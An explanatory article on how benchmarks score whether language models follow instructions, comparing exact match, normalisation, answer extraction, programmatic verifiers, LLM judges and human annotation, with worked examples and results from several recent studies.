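# Limits of accuracy, exact match and LLM judges in scoring whether language models follow instructions

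## Instructions, constraints and the ways a response is scored

Instruction following is a language model's ability to do what a user asks, in the way the user asks for it. A language model is a program that takes a written prompt and returns a written response. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) defines instruction following as meeting the explicit conditions on a response while still doing the task itself. Researchers measure this ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a rule that turns each response into a score. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers now use these benchmarks to train models as well as to compare them, so an error in the scoring rule can affect the models themselves. Much of the difficulty in measuring instruction following comes from the scoring rule, because a rule that checks only whether the answer is right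 can reward a response that ignored half of the instruction and reject one that followed all of it.

### The request and its constraints

An instruction consists of a request, which states the task, and constraints, which set conditions on the response. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VerIF*, write an instruction as a task description plus a set of constraints $C = \{c_1, \dots, c_n\}$. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) uses the same definition, under which a model follows the instruction only if its response meets every constraint.

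In the instruction "Name the capital of Australia in one sentence of at most ten words, in lower case, with no full stop", the request is to name the capital of Australia. The four constraints are that the response must be one sentence, have at most ten words, be in lower case and not contain a full stop.

Constraints vary a good deal. Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, sort them into five groups:

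- content, such as naming the main characters of a novel
- language, such as Victorian English
- style, such as a respectful tone
- format, such as a sonnet
- number, such as a 500-word essay

The line between request and constraint can blur. Without the sonnet, not much is left of the request "write a sonnet about rain". Xue, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CCR-Bench* that format and content depend on each other in many advanced tasks, and that benchmarks across the field miss the hard part by treating them as separate items. Goldstein and colleagues deliberately write content into the constraints. One of their prompts calls for a document on the Ice Hockey World Championships, whose history section must trace the event's origins, use the word "tournament" at least three times and be in German. Tracing the origins is labelled a constraint but functions largely as a request.

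For scoring, it is more useful to divide constraints by what it takes to check them. Peng and colleagues call a constraint hard if simple rules or code can check it, and soft if checking it requires understanding the text. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) gives three bullet points, exactly 100 words and valid JSON (a standard text format for structured data) as examples of hard constraints, and a particular emotional tone as a soft one. Relevance to the question is also soft. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that write code, also labels constraints that only a person can judge, though its scoring does not currently use that label. The Canberra constraints are all hard, or nearly so. A program can easily count words, capitals and full stops, but deciding whether a string of words is a sentence takes a little more than counting. Adding "in a friendly tone" would introduce a soft constraint.

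A pilot experiment by Peng and colleagues shows that the division between hard and soft constraints matters in practice. They took pairs of responses in which the worse one broke only hard constraints or only soft ones, and tested which method could pick out the better one. When the worse response broke hard constraints, automatically generated checking code chose correctly in 60.6% of pairs, and the language model QwQ-32B in 31.5%. When it broke soft constraints, the code chose correctly in 13.2% and the model in 48.1%. Scores can fall below the 50% expected from random guessing, presumably because a method that marks both responses alike has not chosen either. Using code for the hard constraints and the model for the soft ones gave 58.1% overall, which was the best result of the methods they compared but still far from reliable.

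### Answer accuracy and exact match

Accuracy and exact match, the two oldest measures, come from tasks in which each question has one accepted answer. In classification, the model picks a label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. In multiple choice it picks an option, and in short-answer questions it gives a name, a date or a number. Each test item has a reference answer, which the scorer compares with the response.

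Answer accuracy (ACC) is $M/N$, where $N$ is the number of test items and $M$ is the number whose final answer the scorer counts as correct. The definition doesn't specify how the scorer finds the final answer in the response or decides whether it is correct. ACC also does not measure whether the response follows constraints. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) treats accuracy under an ordinary instruction as a measure of competence at the task, and uses a separate measure for obedience.

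Under exact match (EM), a response scores 1 if, after light clean-up, it is the same string as a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. A model's EM score is the average over all items. According to *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020), exact match and accuracy are the same when the answer is a stretch of text from a passage. Researchers do not usually use the term "exact match" for multiple choice, because a chosen option cannot be partly right.

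Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, built the best-known short-answer test. Paid online workers wrote 107,785 questions about 536 Wikipedia articles and marked the words in the article that answered each one. The answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". The researchers considered ease of evaluation an important benefit of such answers over free-form ones. For the questions they held back for testing, they collected at least two further answers from other workers, since two readers may mark slightly different words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still defines exact match by this kind of test, with a clean-up called normalisation that lower-cases the text and removes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". *SAGE-QA* (2026) applies normalisation in the same way.

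Exact match is a sensible choice for such questions. It takes little compute, it is repeatable, and anyone can audit it. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, recommends it where the expected answer has one canonical form, with classification labels as the clearest case. He also points out that it gives zero to a correct explanation whose examples or sentence order differ from the reference answer.

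The use of exact matching has spread well beyond labels. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, and 40.7% used nothing else. Only 17.1% used a language model as a judge, and 13.0% used human ratings. Yet free response was the most common answer format, present in 46.4% of the benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks were not about instruction following, and the review stops in 2024, so the use of language-model judges has probably grown since.

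An instruction with several constraints rarely has only one acceptable response. Zhou and Shbita (2026) argue in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* that such tasks do not even have a finite set of reference answers, so accuracy misses much of what makes a response good. The Canberra instruction is a mild case, because the request has a single right answer. Suppose a benchmark stores "Canberra" as the reference answer, and two models respond as follows.

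| | Response A: "the capital of australia is canberra" | Response B: "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | met | broken |
| At most ten words | met | met |
| Lower case | met | broken |
| No full stop | met | met |
| Exact match with "Canberra" | 0 | 1 |

Both responses name the right city, but only Response A meets every constraint. Response B breaks two, because it is a single word rather than a sentence and it starts with a capital letter. Exact match fails A and passes B, so a benchmark that relies on it ranks B higher, although a user who meant the instruction would prefer A.

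### Programs, judges and people

The alternative is to check the constraints themselves, one at a time or all together. A verdict is the decision on whether a response meets one constraint. A program, another language model or a person can give the verdict.

A verifier is a program that decides whether a response meets one constraint. For the ten-word limit, it splits the response at the spaces, counts the pieces and returns 1 if there are ten or fewer and 0 if there are more. It needs no reference answer and always gives the same result for the same response. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built IFEval, a widely used benchmark, entirely on checks of this kind. A verifier can also accept correct responses that a string comparison would reject. For example, two JSON objects can hold the same data with their fields in a different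 order, and as Raschka suggests, a program that parses them and compares the fields will treat them as equal. But verifiers only work for constraints that someone can write as a rule. In one of Xu and colleagues' sets of tasks, programs check all 2,132 format constraints. In their other set, which concerns matters such as tone and audience, programs could check 2,044 of 10,003 items, and a language model checked the remaining 7,959.

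An LLM judge is a large language model that researchers prompt to score or compare responses. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes two basic set-ups. In one, the judge reads a single response and scores it. In the other, it reads two responses to the same prompt and names the better one or declares a tie. In either set-up, researchers can give the judge a reference solution, which helps with mathematics. Single scores may miss small differences between responses and tend to shift when the judge model changes. Comparisons are more stable, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models being compared.

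In both set-ups, the judge assesses the response as a whole. A judge can also answer a rubric, which is a written yes-or-no question that tests one constraint. Qin and colleagues broke 500 instructions down into 2,250 such questions. One instruction calls for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each opening with the word "CUSTOMER" and a number, and then a two-sentence summary. It becomes eight questions, including whether every review is just one sentence long. The judge in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) instead scores each constraint from 1 to 10, and the researchers then convert the score into a pass or a fail. Xu and colleagues give the judge all of its questions about a task at once.

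Human annotators read the response and judge it themselves. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who recorded separately whether a response failed at the task and whether it satisfied the constraint in the instruction. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. People find it easier to agree on narrow questions. Qin and colleagues had three experts assess the same responses twice, once with an overall mark from 1 to 5 and once with yes-or-no questions, and measured how well the experts agreed on which of two models had done better. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.284 for the overall marks and 0.532 for the questions.

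Researchers also test programs and LLM judges against human verdicts, and they call the verdict they take as correct the gold label. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, recruited 22 students. Two of them judged each response independently, and an inspector made spot checks and re-examined every disagreement until the group reached a consensus. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two annotators, was 0.67 in the first round and 0.87 when annotators later cross-checked the verdicts. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *MCJudgeBench*, had three annotators label the same tenth of their material and found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88. Gold labels are therefore good but not beyond dispute, and some of the errors that researchers attribute to a program or a judge will be cases on which people also disagree.

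Cost is what keeps people from doing all the scoring. On 50 instructions, with responses from five models to each, Qin and colleagues compared their experts with crowd workers and with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time:

| Annotator | Cost | Time | Agreement with the experts' majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts | $1,416.00 | 24 hours | 100%, by definition |
| Crowd workers | $187.50 | 36 hours | 84% |
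| GPT-4 | $19.40 | 1 hour | 89% |

The model was cheaper and faster than the crowd workers, and its judgments were closer to the experts'. The five-point gap is weak evidence with only 50 instructions, but the model cost about a seventieth as much as the experts, which helps explain why LLM judges spread.

Benchmarks commonly combine the verdicts, whatever their source, in two ways. The constraint-level score is the share of all constraints that the responses meet. The prompt-level score is the share of prompts for which the response meets every constraint. Response A gets full credit on both scores. Response B meets two of four constraints, so it gets half credit on the constraint-level score and none on the prompt-level score.

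## How exact match compares a response with a reference answer

A program that scores by exact match works in four steps. It extracts an answer from the response, normalises that answer, compares it with the reference answer, and averages the resulting ones and zeros over all the test items. For $N$ items,

$$\mathrm{EM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{r \in R_i}\ \mathbf{1}\big[\,n(e(y_i)) = n(r)\,\big]$$

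where $y_i$ is the model's response to item $i$, $e$ is extraction, $n$ is normalisation and $R_i$ is the set of reference answers for that item. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the two strings are identical and 0 otherwise, and the maximum means that a match with any one reference answer is enough. The constraints do not appear in the formula. A broken constraint can lower the score only if it leaves a difference between the two strings after extraction and normalisation.

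With "Canberra" as the reference answer, we can add a Response C to the two responses to the Canberra instruction: "The capital of Australia is Canberra." Response C is a short, correct sentence, but its capital letters and full stop break two of the four constraints.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | the capital of australia is canberra | Canberra | The capital of Australia is Canberra. |
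| After normalisation | capital of australia is canberra | canberra | capital of australia is canberra |
| Exact match without extraction | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Exact match after extracting the city | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Constraints met | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Without extraction, the program treats the whole response as the answer, so only B matches. Normalisation turns A and C into the same string. It removes capitals and punctuation, which are the only evidence of whether a response followed the user's request for lower case and no full stop. A longer reference answer would not help, because C would match even if the benchmark stored Response A itself as the reference. Normalisation also removes "the", which takes A from six words to five, so a word count made after this step could be wrong.

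Extraction discards still more. A program that searches the response for a city name returns "Canberra" or "canberra" from all three responses, so all three score 1. That corrects the unfair zero for A, but it discards the sentence and its length. Both steps usefully remove differences that have no bearing on whether the model knows the capital of Australia, but those same differences determine whether a response meets constraints on format and length.

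### Finding the answer in the response

Extracting the answer from a response became a serious problem when models started to answer at length. Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues (2024) reported in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* that instruction-following models tend to surround an answer with extra information, which makes exact match unreliable.

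Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. One of the benchmarks, RedSage-Bench, consists of multiple-choice questions and comes with three scoring rules. Exact match requires the response to be the right answer and nothing else. Prefix match requires only that the response begin with it. The third rule uses a pattern search to pull the chosen option out of the text. The researchers applied all three to the same stored responses, so any difference comes from the scoring. These are the results for six of the models, in per cent:

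| Model | Exact match | Prefix match | Pattern search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| Foundation-Sec | 79.1 | 79.1 | 78.2 |
| Llama-3.3 | 61.3 | 85.8 | 85.1 |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8 | 86.0 | 85.3 |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3 | 80.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25.5 |

Primus-Merged, a model specialised for cybersecurity, often gave the correct letter first and then continued in prose. Prefix match accepts such a response, but exact match rejects it. The choice between these two rules changed the score by less than two points for six of the ten models and by 24.5 to 79.7 points for the other four. Someone who sees only a model's exact-match score cannot tell which group the model belongs to. The choice can also change which of two models scores higher, as Foundation-Sec leads RedSage-Qwen3 by 68 points under exact match but trails it by 7 under prefix match.

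A looser extraction rule can also cause errors, by mistaking other text for an answer. On another benchmark in the audit, SECURE, Primus-Merged frequently repeated the list of options before discussing the question. The extraction program took the first option letter it found, which could be the "A" at the top of the repeated list. When GPT-5.4 was tested on the benchmark SecEval, all 2,189 requests failed because the benchmark limited responses to five tokens (word fragments), while the service that ran the model accepted no limit below 16. The scoring program stored the error messages as responses, found occasional letters from A to D in them, and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

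When a program can't extract an answer from a response, one scoring convention leaves the item out of the average and another counts it as wrong. In one task, models had to match a description of a software flaw to a code from a standard catalogue and put only the code on the last line. The program found a code in two of Gemma-4's 1,000 responses, and both were correct. Gemma-4 therefore scored 100.0% under the benchmark's own convention, which leaves out responses with no extracted answer, but would score 0.2% if those responses counted as wrong. Answer accuracy is defined as the number of correct answers divided by the number of test items, which gives 0.2% here, but that figure is no better than 100.0% as an estimate of what the model knows. When Berriche and colleagues reran the task with standardised prompts, settings and scoring, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

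Standardising the whole procedure in this way moved nine of the ten models by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. The prompts and generation settings also changed, so answer extraction accounts for only part of this movement.

Extracting a list of answers can go wrong in more places than extracting a single answer. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, in which secondary-school students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. Most tasks ask for several answers in order, and the scorer compares them with the reference list position by position, so one missing or shifted line can cause a whole run of correct answers to be marked wrong.

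The researchers wrote a program to remove item labels, formatting marks and similar clutter, and scored the same responses before and after. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 52.8% to 68.1% on exact match and from 61.0 to 75.1 on a combined score. The combined score is the geometric mean of exact match and chrF, a measure that gives partial credit for shared runs of characters. Gemini 3.6 Flash rose from 37.3% to 45.0% on exact match and overtook GPT 5.6 Sol, which stayed at 43.1%. Gemini also overtook GPT 5.6 Sol on the combined score. The researchers then sent the two highest-scoring frontier models to the Olympiad's human jury. Based on the scores before clean-up, they would have sent GPT 5.6 Sol instead of Gemini.

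### The right answer in different words

Even when extraction works, the comparison can reject a correct answer because of its wording. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tests models on the rules of Australian medical practice, such as which patients qualify for a funded vaccine. Models fill in a form for each of 142 questions, and an answer counts as correct only if every field matches the reference exactly. They answer each question twice, first unaided and then with the relevant rule in the prompt. If a model is marked wrong both times, this looks like a failure of reasoning, because the second prompt supplied the rule.

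In an early version of the results, 168 of 3,042 pairs of answers fell into that category. Epstein inspected the questions behind most of them and found that many of the answers were right. Models had written "the entire limb" where the reference was "entire_limb", and "only if clinically necessary" where it was "clinically necessary". One range of numbers failed because the model used a longer dash than the reference.

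Epstein measured the effect of more thorough normalisation. Nine of the affected questions accounted for 107 of the pairs that were wrong both times. A program that standardised case, underscores, dashes and leading articles would have fixed 25 of these pairs. Most of the others were paraphrases, which clean-up rules are unlikely to cover.

Epstein instead added a list of permitted answers to each of the nine questions and ran every model on them again. The number of pairs that were wrong both times fell from 107 to 16. The other 91 may not all have been false rejections because, as Epstein points out, recognising an answer in a list is easier than producing one, and the experiment cannot separate this effect from the effect of wording. One converted question went from no correct unaided answers to 27 correct out of 28 models, which fits either explanation. On another, the list did not give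 the answer away, since 13 of 28 models still chose "no exception applies" with both the options and the rule in the prompt, although the rule allowed for exceptional circumstances. The safest reading is that wording caused at least 25 of the 107 failures and probably many more.

Scoring all answers more leniently is risky, because a small difference in wording can also be a real error. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) asked models to extract information into JSON and counted the share of individual values that matched the reference exactly. Two of the values scored zero because they differed from the reference by one word. In the first, the reference was "ISBN: 978-1-118-90210-3" and the model left out the prefix. The number still identifies the same book, and most users would not mind. In the second, the reference was "country music artist" and the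 model wrote "American country music artist". Nothing in the source text supported "American", so the model had made it up.

Partial credit is the usual alternative to an all-or-nothing comparison. The standard measure is F1, which combines precision, the share of what the model returned that is correct, with recall, the share of the correct material that the model returned:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

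Applied to words, F1 equals twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two strings. The response with the invented "American" shares three words with the reference, and the two strings have seven words in total, so it scores $6/7$, or 0.86. In another example from Singh and colleagues, a model wrote "First of December" where the reference was "December 1st". The date is correct, but the strings share only one word and have five in total, so F1 is $2/5$, or 0.40. The response with the invented word therefore scores more than twice as high as the harmless rewording. F1 doesn't help with constraints either. Responses A and C to the Canberra instruction both score $2/6$, or 0.33, because F1 uses the same normalisation as exact match.

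### How much difference to accept

How a benchmark scores near misses can change the overall conclusion drawn from it. In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026) asked five models to extract facts from 52 scientific papers. For a typical query, a model had to list each group of people studied, with its size and country. The researchers counted each such record as correct only if every field matched, and calculated F1 over the records in each paper.

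They then scored the results at three levels of strictness. The strict level accepted only exact matches, the medium level also accepted answers with more detail than the reference, and the lenient level accepted answers with less detail as well. On queries that asked for linked facts about the groups studied, average F1 was 20.7 at the strict level, 42.7 at the medium and 71.3 at the lenient. The models could therefore seem nearly useless or fairly good at this work, depending on how strictly their answers were scored.

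The lenient figure can overstate how often a model's answers are adequate. If a paper studied "children aged 5–18 years" and a model returned "children", the lenient level accepts the answer, but a researcher combining results across studies may need the ages. The problem is worse in instruction following, because the missing detail may be what a constraint asked for.

More lenient matching helped less with other queries in the same experiment. For those about links between variables, along with units, statistical methods or the size of an effect, F1 rose only from 35.8 to 47.2, so most of the failures were probably real mistakes. Final answers calculated across papers, such as the number of countries or the average sample size, scored 39.0 at all three levels of leniency for facts about the groups studied. A count has no wording to match leniently, and a model that missed one country gets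 the wrong total however well it described the others.

An LLM judge, rather than a string comparison, labeled each record as exact, over-detailed, under-detailed or wrong. Tan and colleagues had two people label 100 of the pairs, and where the two agreed, the judge gave the same label 85% of the time. The researchers used a judge because different strings, such as "USA" and "United States", can have the same meaning and similar strings can have different meanings. A literal comparison would presumably have produced a score even lower than 20.7.

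### Reference answers that are wrong or cannot exist

All of these comparisons assume that the reference answer is right. One question in AusClinBench asked how long a teenager should receive preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever. Epstein had taken the reference from a 2017 review, but the Australian guideline changed in 2020. Of the 28 models, 19 gave the current rule and were marked wrong, while 8 gave the outdated rule and were marked right. In the cybersecurity audit, Berriche and colleagues looked for questions on which at least half of the models gave the same answer and it differed from the reference. An automated check of 998 of these against authoritative sources confirmed 238 reference errors. One reference answer gave the total length of a packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data as 60 bytes instead of 52. The researchers chose these questions because they looked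 suspicious, so the 24% error rate does not apply to the benchmarks as a whole.

Benchmark builders can correct a faulty reference, but they cannot write a usable one for an open-ended instruction. Storing several references works when there are few acceptable answers, as in SQuAD. It is already harder for the Canberra instruction, because "canberra is the capital of australia", "australia's capital is canberra" and "it is canberra" all satisfy every constraint, yet none is identical to Response A. A patient builder could perhaps list most of the acceptable answers.

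Exact match cannot usefully score a 500-word essay. If a good essay has just 100 places where either of two wordings would do, it has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, acceptable versions, even without changing the argument or the order of the points. A model will practically never reproduce the reference version, so every model scores zero and the benchmark cannot distinguish between them.

Replacing exact match with word overlap produces varied scores, but they reflect similarity to the reference rather than whether the response follows the instruction. If the instruction forbids a certain word, an essay that copies the reference and adds that word gets almost full marks, far more than an original essay that obeys the instruction.

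One task in the linguistics challenge asked only for an explanation, and Sánchez and colleagues left it out of the automatic scoring because no program of this kind could grade it. The human jury, which graded explanations as well as answers, gave the two strongest systems about four points more than the automatic score did, and the three weaker ones 12 to 14 points less. The researchers attribute part of the difference to correct reasoning in prose, which only the jury credited.

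### Where exact match works, and what better extraction can fix

Some instructions require one particular string, and exact match is well suited to scoring responses to them. If the instruction is "Reply with the letter of the correct option and nothing else", then "B" is right and "The answer is B." is wrong, even if B is the correct option. A direct comparison, with no extraction or normalisation, tests the request and the constraints together. If the Canberra instruction asked for the city's name alone, with a capital letter and no punctuation, Response B would be the only correct one of the three, and a direct comparison would pass it and reject the others. With normalisation, "canberra." would wrongly pass too.

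Many useful questions come close to this. In AusClinBench, 202 of the 228 answer fields are numbers, yes-or-no values or choices from a fixed list. Epstein kept exact match for every field, including the few that still take free text. On the questions with free-text fields, extra normalisation would have changed only 20 of 458 wrong answers, so few correct answers were still rejected for differences that normalisation could remove. Exact match also made the rheumatic fever error easy to fix, because Epstein could correct the reference answer and rescore the stored unaided answers without rerunning any models.

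Exact match can also rank models correctly when its individual scores are inaccurate. In the linguistics challenge, the combined automatic score ranked the five systems that went to the jury in the same order as the jury did. This is limited support, because there were only five systems and their jury marks ranged so widely, from 2.5 to 79.5 out of 100, that almost any sensible measure would have ranked them the same way.

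Many of the errors come from extraction, and the evidence suggests that better extraction removes a large share of them. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, extracted an answer from 99.9% of responses using a series of text patterns backed by a small language model. Human annotators agreed with the system on 98.7% of the 1,280 items they reviewed. The system had marked most of those items wrong or unreadable, so the check is a better test of false rejections than of false acceptances. Berriche and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to extract and grade answers, and it was right on 113 of 120 deliberately difficult cases. Its seven errors included giving credit to a response that never settled on an answer.

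For questions with short answers, good extraction largely solves the problem of identifying the model's answer. It doesn't check whether the response follows the constraints, and it can hide violations that a cruder method would have penalized. Before relaxing the format rules, Berriche and colleagues checked that none of their eight benchmarks was meant to test whether models follow a format. That justification doesn't apply to a benchmark of instruction following.

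In the linguistics challenge, the clean-up program hid formatting errors. The prompt asked for either a JSON list or one answer per line without numbering, and Sánchez and colleagues measured how often the responses had the expected line format. The program raised the scores and also this figure, from 92.9% to 100% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 14.3% to 78.6% for a weaker model, MiniMax M3, although neither model had followed the instruction any better. A person using MiniMax M3 without the program would receive the original responses, most of which had the wrong format.

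The two aims conflict in the cybersecurity audit, where models had to rate the severity of a software flaw with a standard code and put the code on the final line. In one response, Primus-Merged gave the correct code but then added unrelated text, for a total of 32 lines. This response gets no credit under a published extraction rule that uses only the final line, but full credit under another that uses the last code anywhere in the response. For Primus-Merged, the two rules disagreed on 96.5% of the questions where at least one of them extracted a code. The final-line rule detects the broken constraint but records it as a wrong answer, while the other rule credits the right answer but does not register the broken constraint. Separating a format failure from a gap in knowledge therefore requires a second measurement.

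## Why one accuracy figure cannot separate knowledge from obedience

A response can give the right answer or a wrong one, and it can meet its constraints or break them, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose the instruction is "Name the capital of Australia in capital letters and write nothing else", and the reference answer is "CANBERRA". A direct comparison without normalisation scores the four outcomes as follows:

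| | Constraints met | Constraints broken |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | "CANBERRA" scores 1 | "Canberra" scores 0 |
| Wrong answer | "SYDNEY" scores 0 | "Sydney" scores 0 |

The exact-match score is the share of responses that are correct and also meet the constraints. It groups all other responses together, although they need different fixes. For example, if a prompt asks for Australia's capital in uppercase, "Canberra" and "SYDNEY" both count as failures, but converting the output to uppercase with one line of code would correct only "Canberra".

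### What a score of 60% can mean

Let $K$, for knowledge, be the share of responses that give the right answer in any form. Let $F$, for obedience, be the share that meet every constraint, and let $S$ be the exact-match score. Very different models can have the same $S$ of 60%:

| | Right, met | Right, broken | Wrong, met | Wrong, broken | $K$ | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect obedience | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
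| Perfect knowledge | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Independent failures | 60% | 20% | 15% | 5% | 80% | 75% |
| Overlapping failures | 60% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 70% | 70% |

$S$ cannot exceed either $K$ or $F$. The share of responses that succeed in at least one respect is $K + F - S$, which cannot exceed 100%. From a score of 60%, we can therefore infer only that $K$ and $F$ are each at least 60% and add up to at most 160%.

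If the two kinds of failure are independent, $S = K \times F$, and any two of the numbers determine the third. But independence is a strong assumption. *ReasonIF* (2025) found that models follow instructions about their written reasoning less often as the problems get harder. If the same is true of instructions about final answers, models will both answer wrongly and disobey more often on hard questions, so the two kinds of failure will tend to occur together.

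Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SciMIF*, measured all four combinations of correctness and obedience. They took science questions with known answers and added constraints that left the answer valid, such as a unit, a JSON format or all capitals. For every model, fewer than 30% of responses were right and met all the constraints. About 20% were right but broke at least one, so at least roughly two in five correct answers broke a constraint. For several models, over 30% of responses met every constraint but were wrong. Correctness and obedience were only weakly associated, so the independence assumption may be close to true here.

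### The same questions with altered answers

Another way to separate the two abilities is to keep the question fixed and change what the model must do with the answer. Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *KCIF*, took questions from five datasets:

- MMLU-Pro, exam questions in 14 subjects with up to ten options
- MathQA, mathematical word problems
- BoolQ, true-or-false questions about a passage
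- PIQA, questions about everyday physical tasks
- Winogrande, sentences with a blank and two words to choose from

The benchmark combines multiple-choice questions with 13 simple instructions, such as to print the correct option in capitals, reverse it, add one to it if it is a number, or sort the incorrect options. Because each question has a fixed list of options, a program can apply the instruction and store the result as the reference answer. The model may reason first, and exact match then compares its final output with the reference answer. People find these tasks easy; two computer scientists who tried 75 of them got 98.67% and 94.67% right.

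GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, scored 0.81 when it only had to give the label of the correct option. It lost 0.29 on average over the five groups of instructions that changed the output further:

| What the model must print | Example of a correct output | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Label of the correct option | "c" | 0.81 |
| Text of the correct option | "desks" | 0.77 |
| That text in another case or reversed | "DeSkS" | 0.49 |
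| The correct number plus one | "1251" for 1250 | 0.49 |
| The correct answer in a new format | "1250.00" for 1250 | 0.44 |
| A list or string made from the incorrect options | "n" for "Logan" | 0.53 |
| A string made from all the options | "ny" for "Megan" and "Lindsey" | 0.63 |

Plain accuracy did not predict the size of the loss. Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B both started at 0.79, but Qwen lost 0.31 on average and Llama lost 0.41.

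Some of the loss in accuracy has causes other than disobedience. Models process text in pieces of several letters, which makes long sentences hard to reverse, so a failed reversal may be due to inability. Exact match also penalised responses that dropped a full stop or corrected a typing error in an option. The groups use different mixes of questions because the instruction to add one only makes sense for numbers.

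The last group in the table requires no knowledge. A model can join the final letters of "Megan" and "Lindsey" without knowing which name fills the blank, so a model that always followed the instructions would score 1.00. GPT-4o fell 0.37 short of that, about twice the 0.18 by which it fell below its baseline. The benchmark itself may account for some of this gap. One example asks for the options 124%, 120%, 96%, 90% and 64% in alphabetical order, followed by the last digit of each. The reference answer, "40604", follows numerical order. Alphabetical order gives "04406", so a model that took the instruction literally would be marked wrong.

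Murthy and colleagues also included distractors, which are instructions that should change nothing. One PIQA question asks how to winterise windows, and the prompt tells the model to add one to the answer if it is a number. The answer is a phrase about weather stripping, so the model should output it unchanged. Compared with the instruction to print the answer's text, most distractors lowered the scores of the largest models by 10–15%. Instructions to reverse the answer and alternate its case, which apply only partly or not at all to numbers, lowered them by 35%. Adding an irrelevant condition to a benchmark's prompts can thus lower measured accuracy even when the correct answers stay the same.

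### Sorting the errors

The fixed options also make it possible to predict many wrong outputs. For the instructions that change, format or increment the correct answer, Murthy and colleagues built two sets of such outputs for each question. The set of knowledge errors contains the wrong options, with or without the instruction applied to them. The set of instruction errors contains labels where the prompt asked for text, options left unchanged, and typical slips such as starting with the wrong case. In one Winogrande question the options are "doors" and "desks", the correct option is "desks", and the model must alternate the case of the letters, starting with a capital:

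| Output | Classification |
|---|---|
| "DeSkS" | correct |
| "desks" or "dEsKs" | instruction error |
| "DoOrS" | knowledge error |
| "doors" | both |

A single response can give the wrong answer and also disobey the instruction. For example, Gemma-2-9B had to print "HEADPHONE" but printed "clock", which is the wrong word and in the wrong case. A method that assigned each error to only one category would undercount one kind of failure.

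The sets covered about 80% of errors. The researchers suspect that the rest are mostly severe instruction failures, but an output that matches none of the options gives no direct evidence of what the model knew. These unmatched errors are also unevenly distributed. For the smallest Llama model, they made up nearly 48% of all outputs on the text-changing instructions. Even a clean instruction error is imperfect evidence of knowledge, since a model that guesses between "doors" and "desks" will pick the right word half the time.

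### Newer models

The models in KCIF date from 2024, and the losses on its simplest instructions may since have shrunk. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* ran a similar test on the Qwen3.5 family, in sizes from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered every question normally and then under a conflicting instruction: choose a wrong option, report the opposite sentiment, or return twice the answer. The failure rate is the share of repeated original answers among the questions that the model had got right under the normal instruction:

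$$\mathrm{IFFR} = P(\text{original answer under the conflicting instruction} \mid \text{right under the normal one})$$

Counting only the questions a model can answer can change how obedient it appears. The smallest model could solve only 8.7% of a set of 180 arithmetic problems. When told to double the answer, it returned the original answer only 14.8% of the time across the full set, which looks fairly obedient, but it failed to double the answer 60.7% of the time on the problems it could solve. The second rate is uncertain because it is based on only about 16 problems.

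On school science questions from the ARC-Challenge dataset, the failure rate fell from 79.8% for the smallest model to 0.5% for the largest. The decline was less regular elsewhere, and on the arithmetic set the rate rose from 5.2% at 9 billion parameters to 17.7% at 27 billion. For mathematics, the rate also excludes some failures, because a model that returns neither the original number nor its double does not count as ignoring the instruction.

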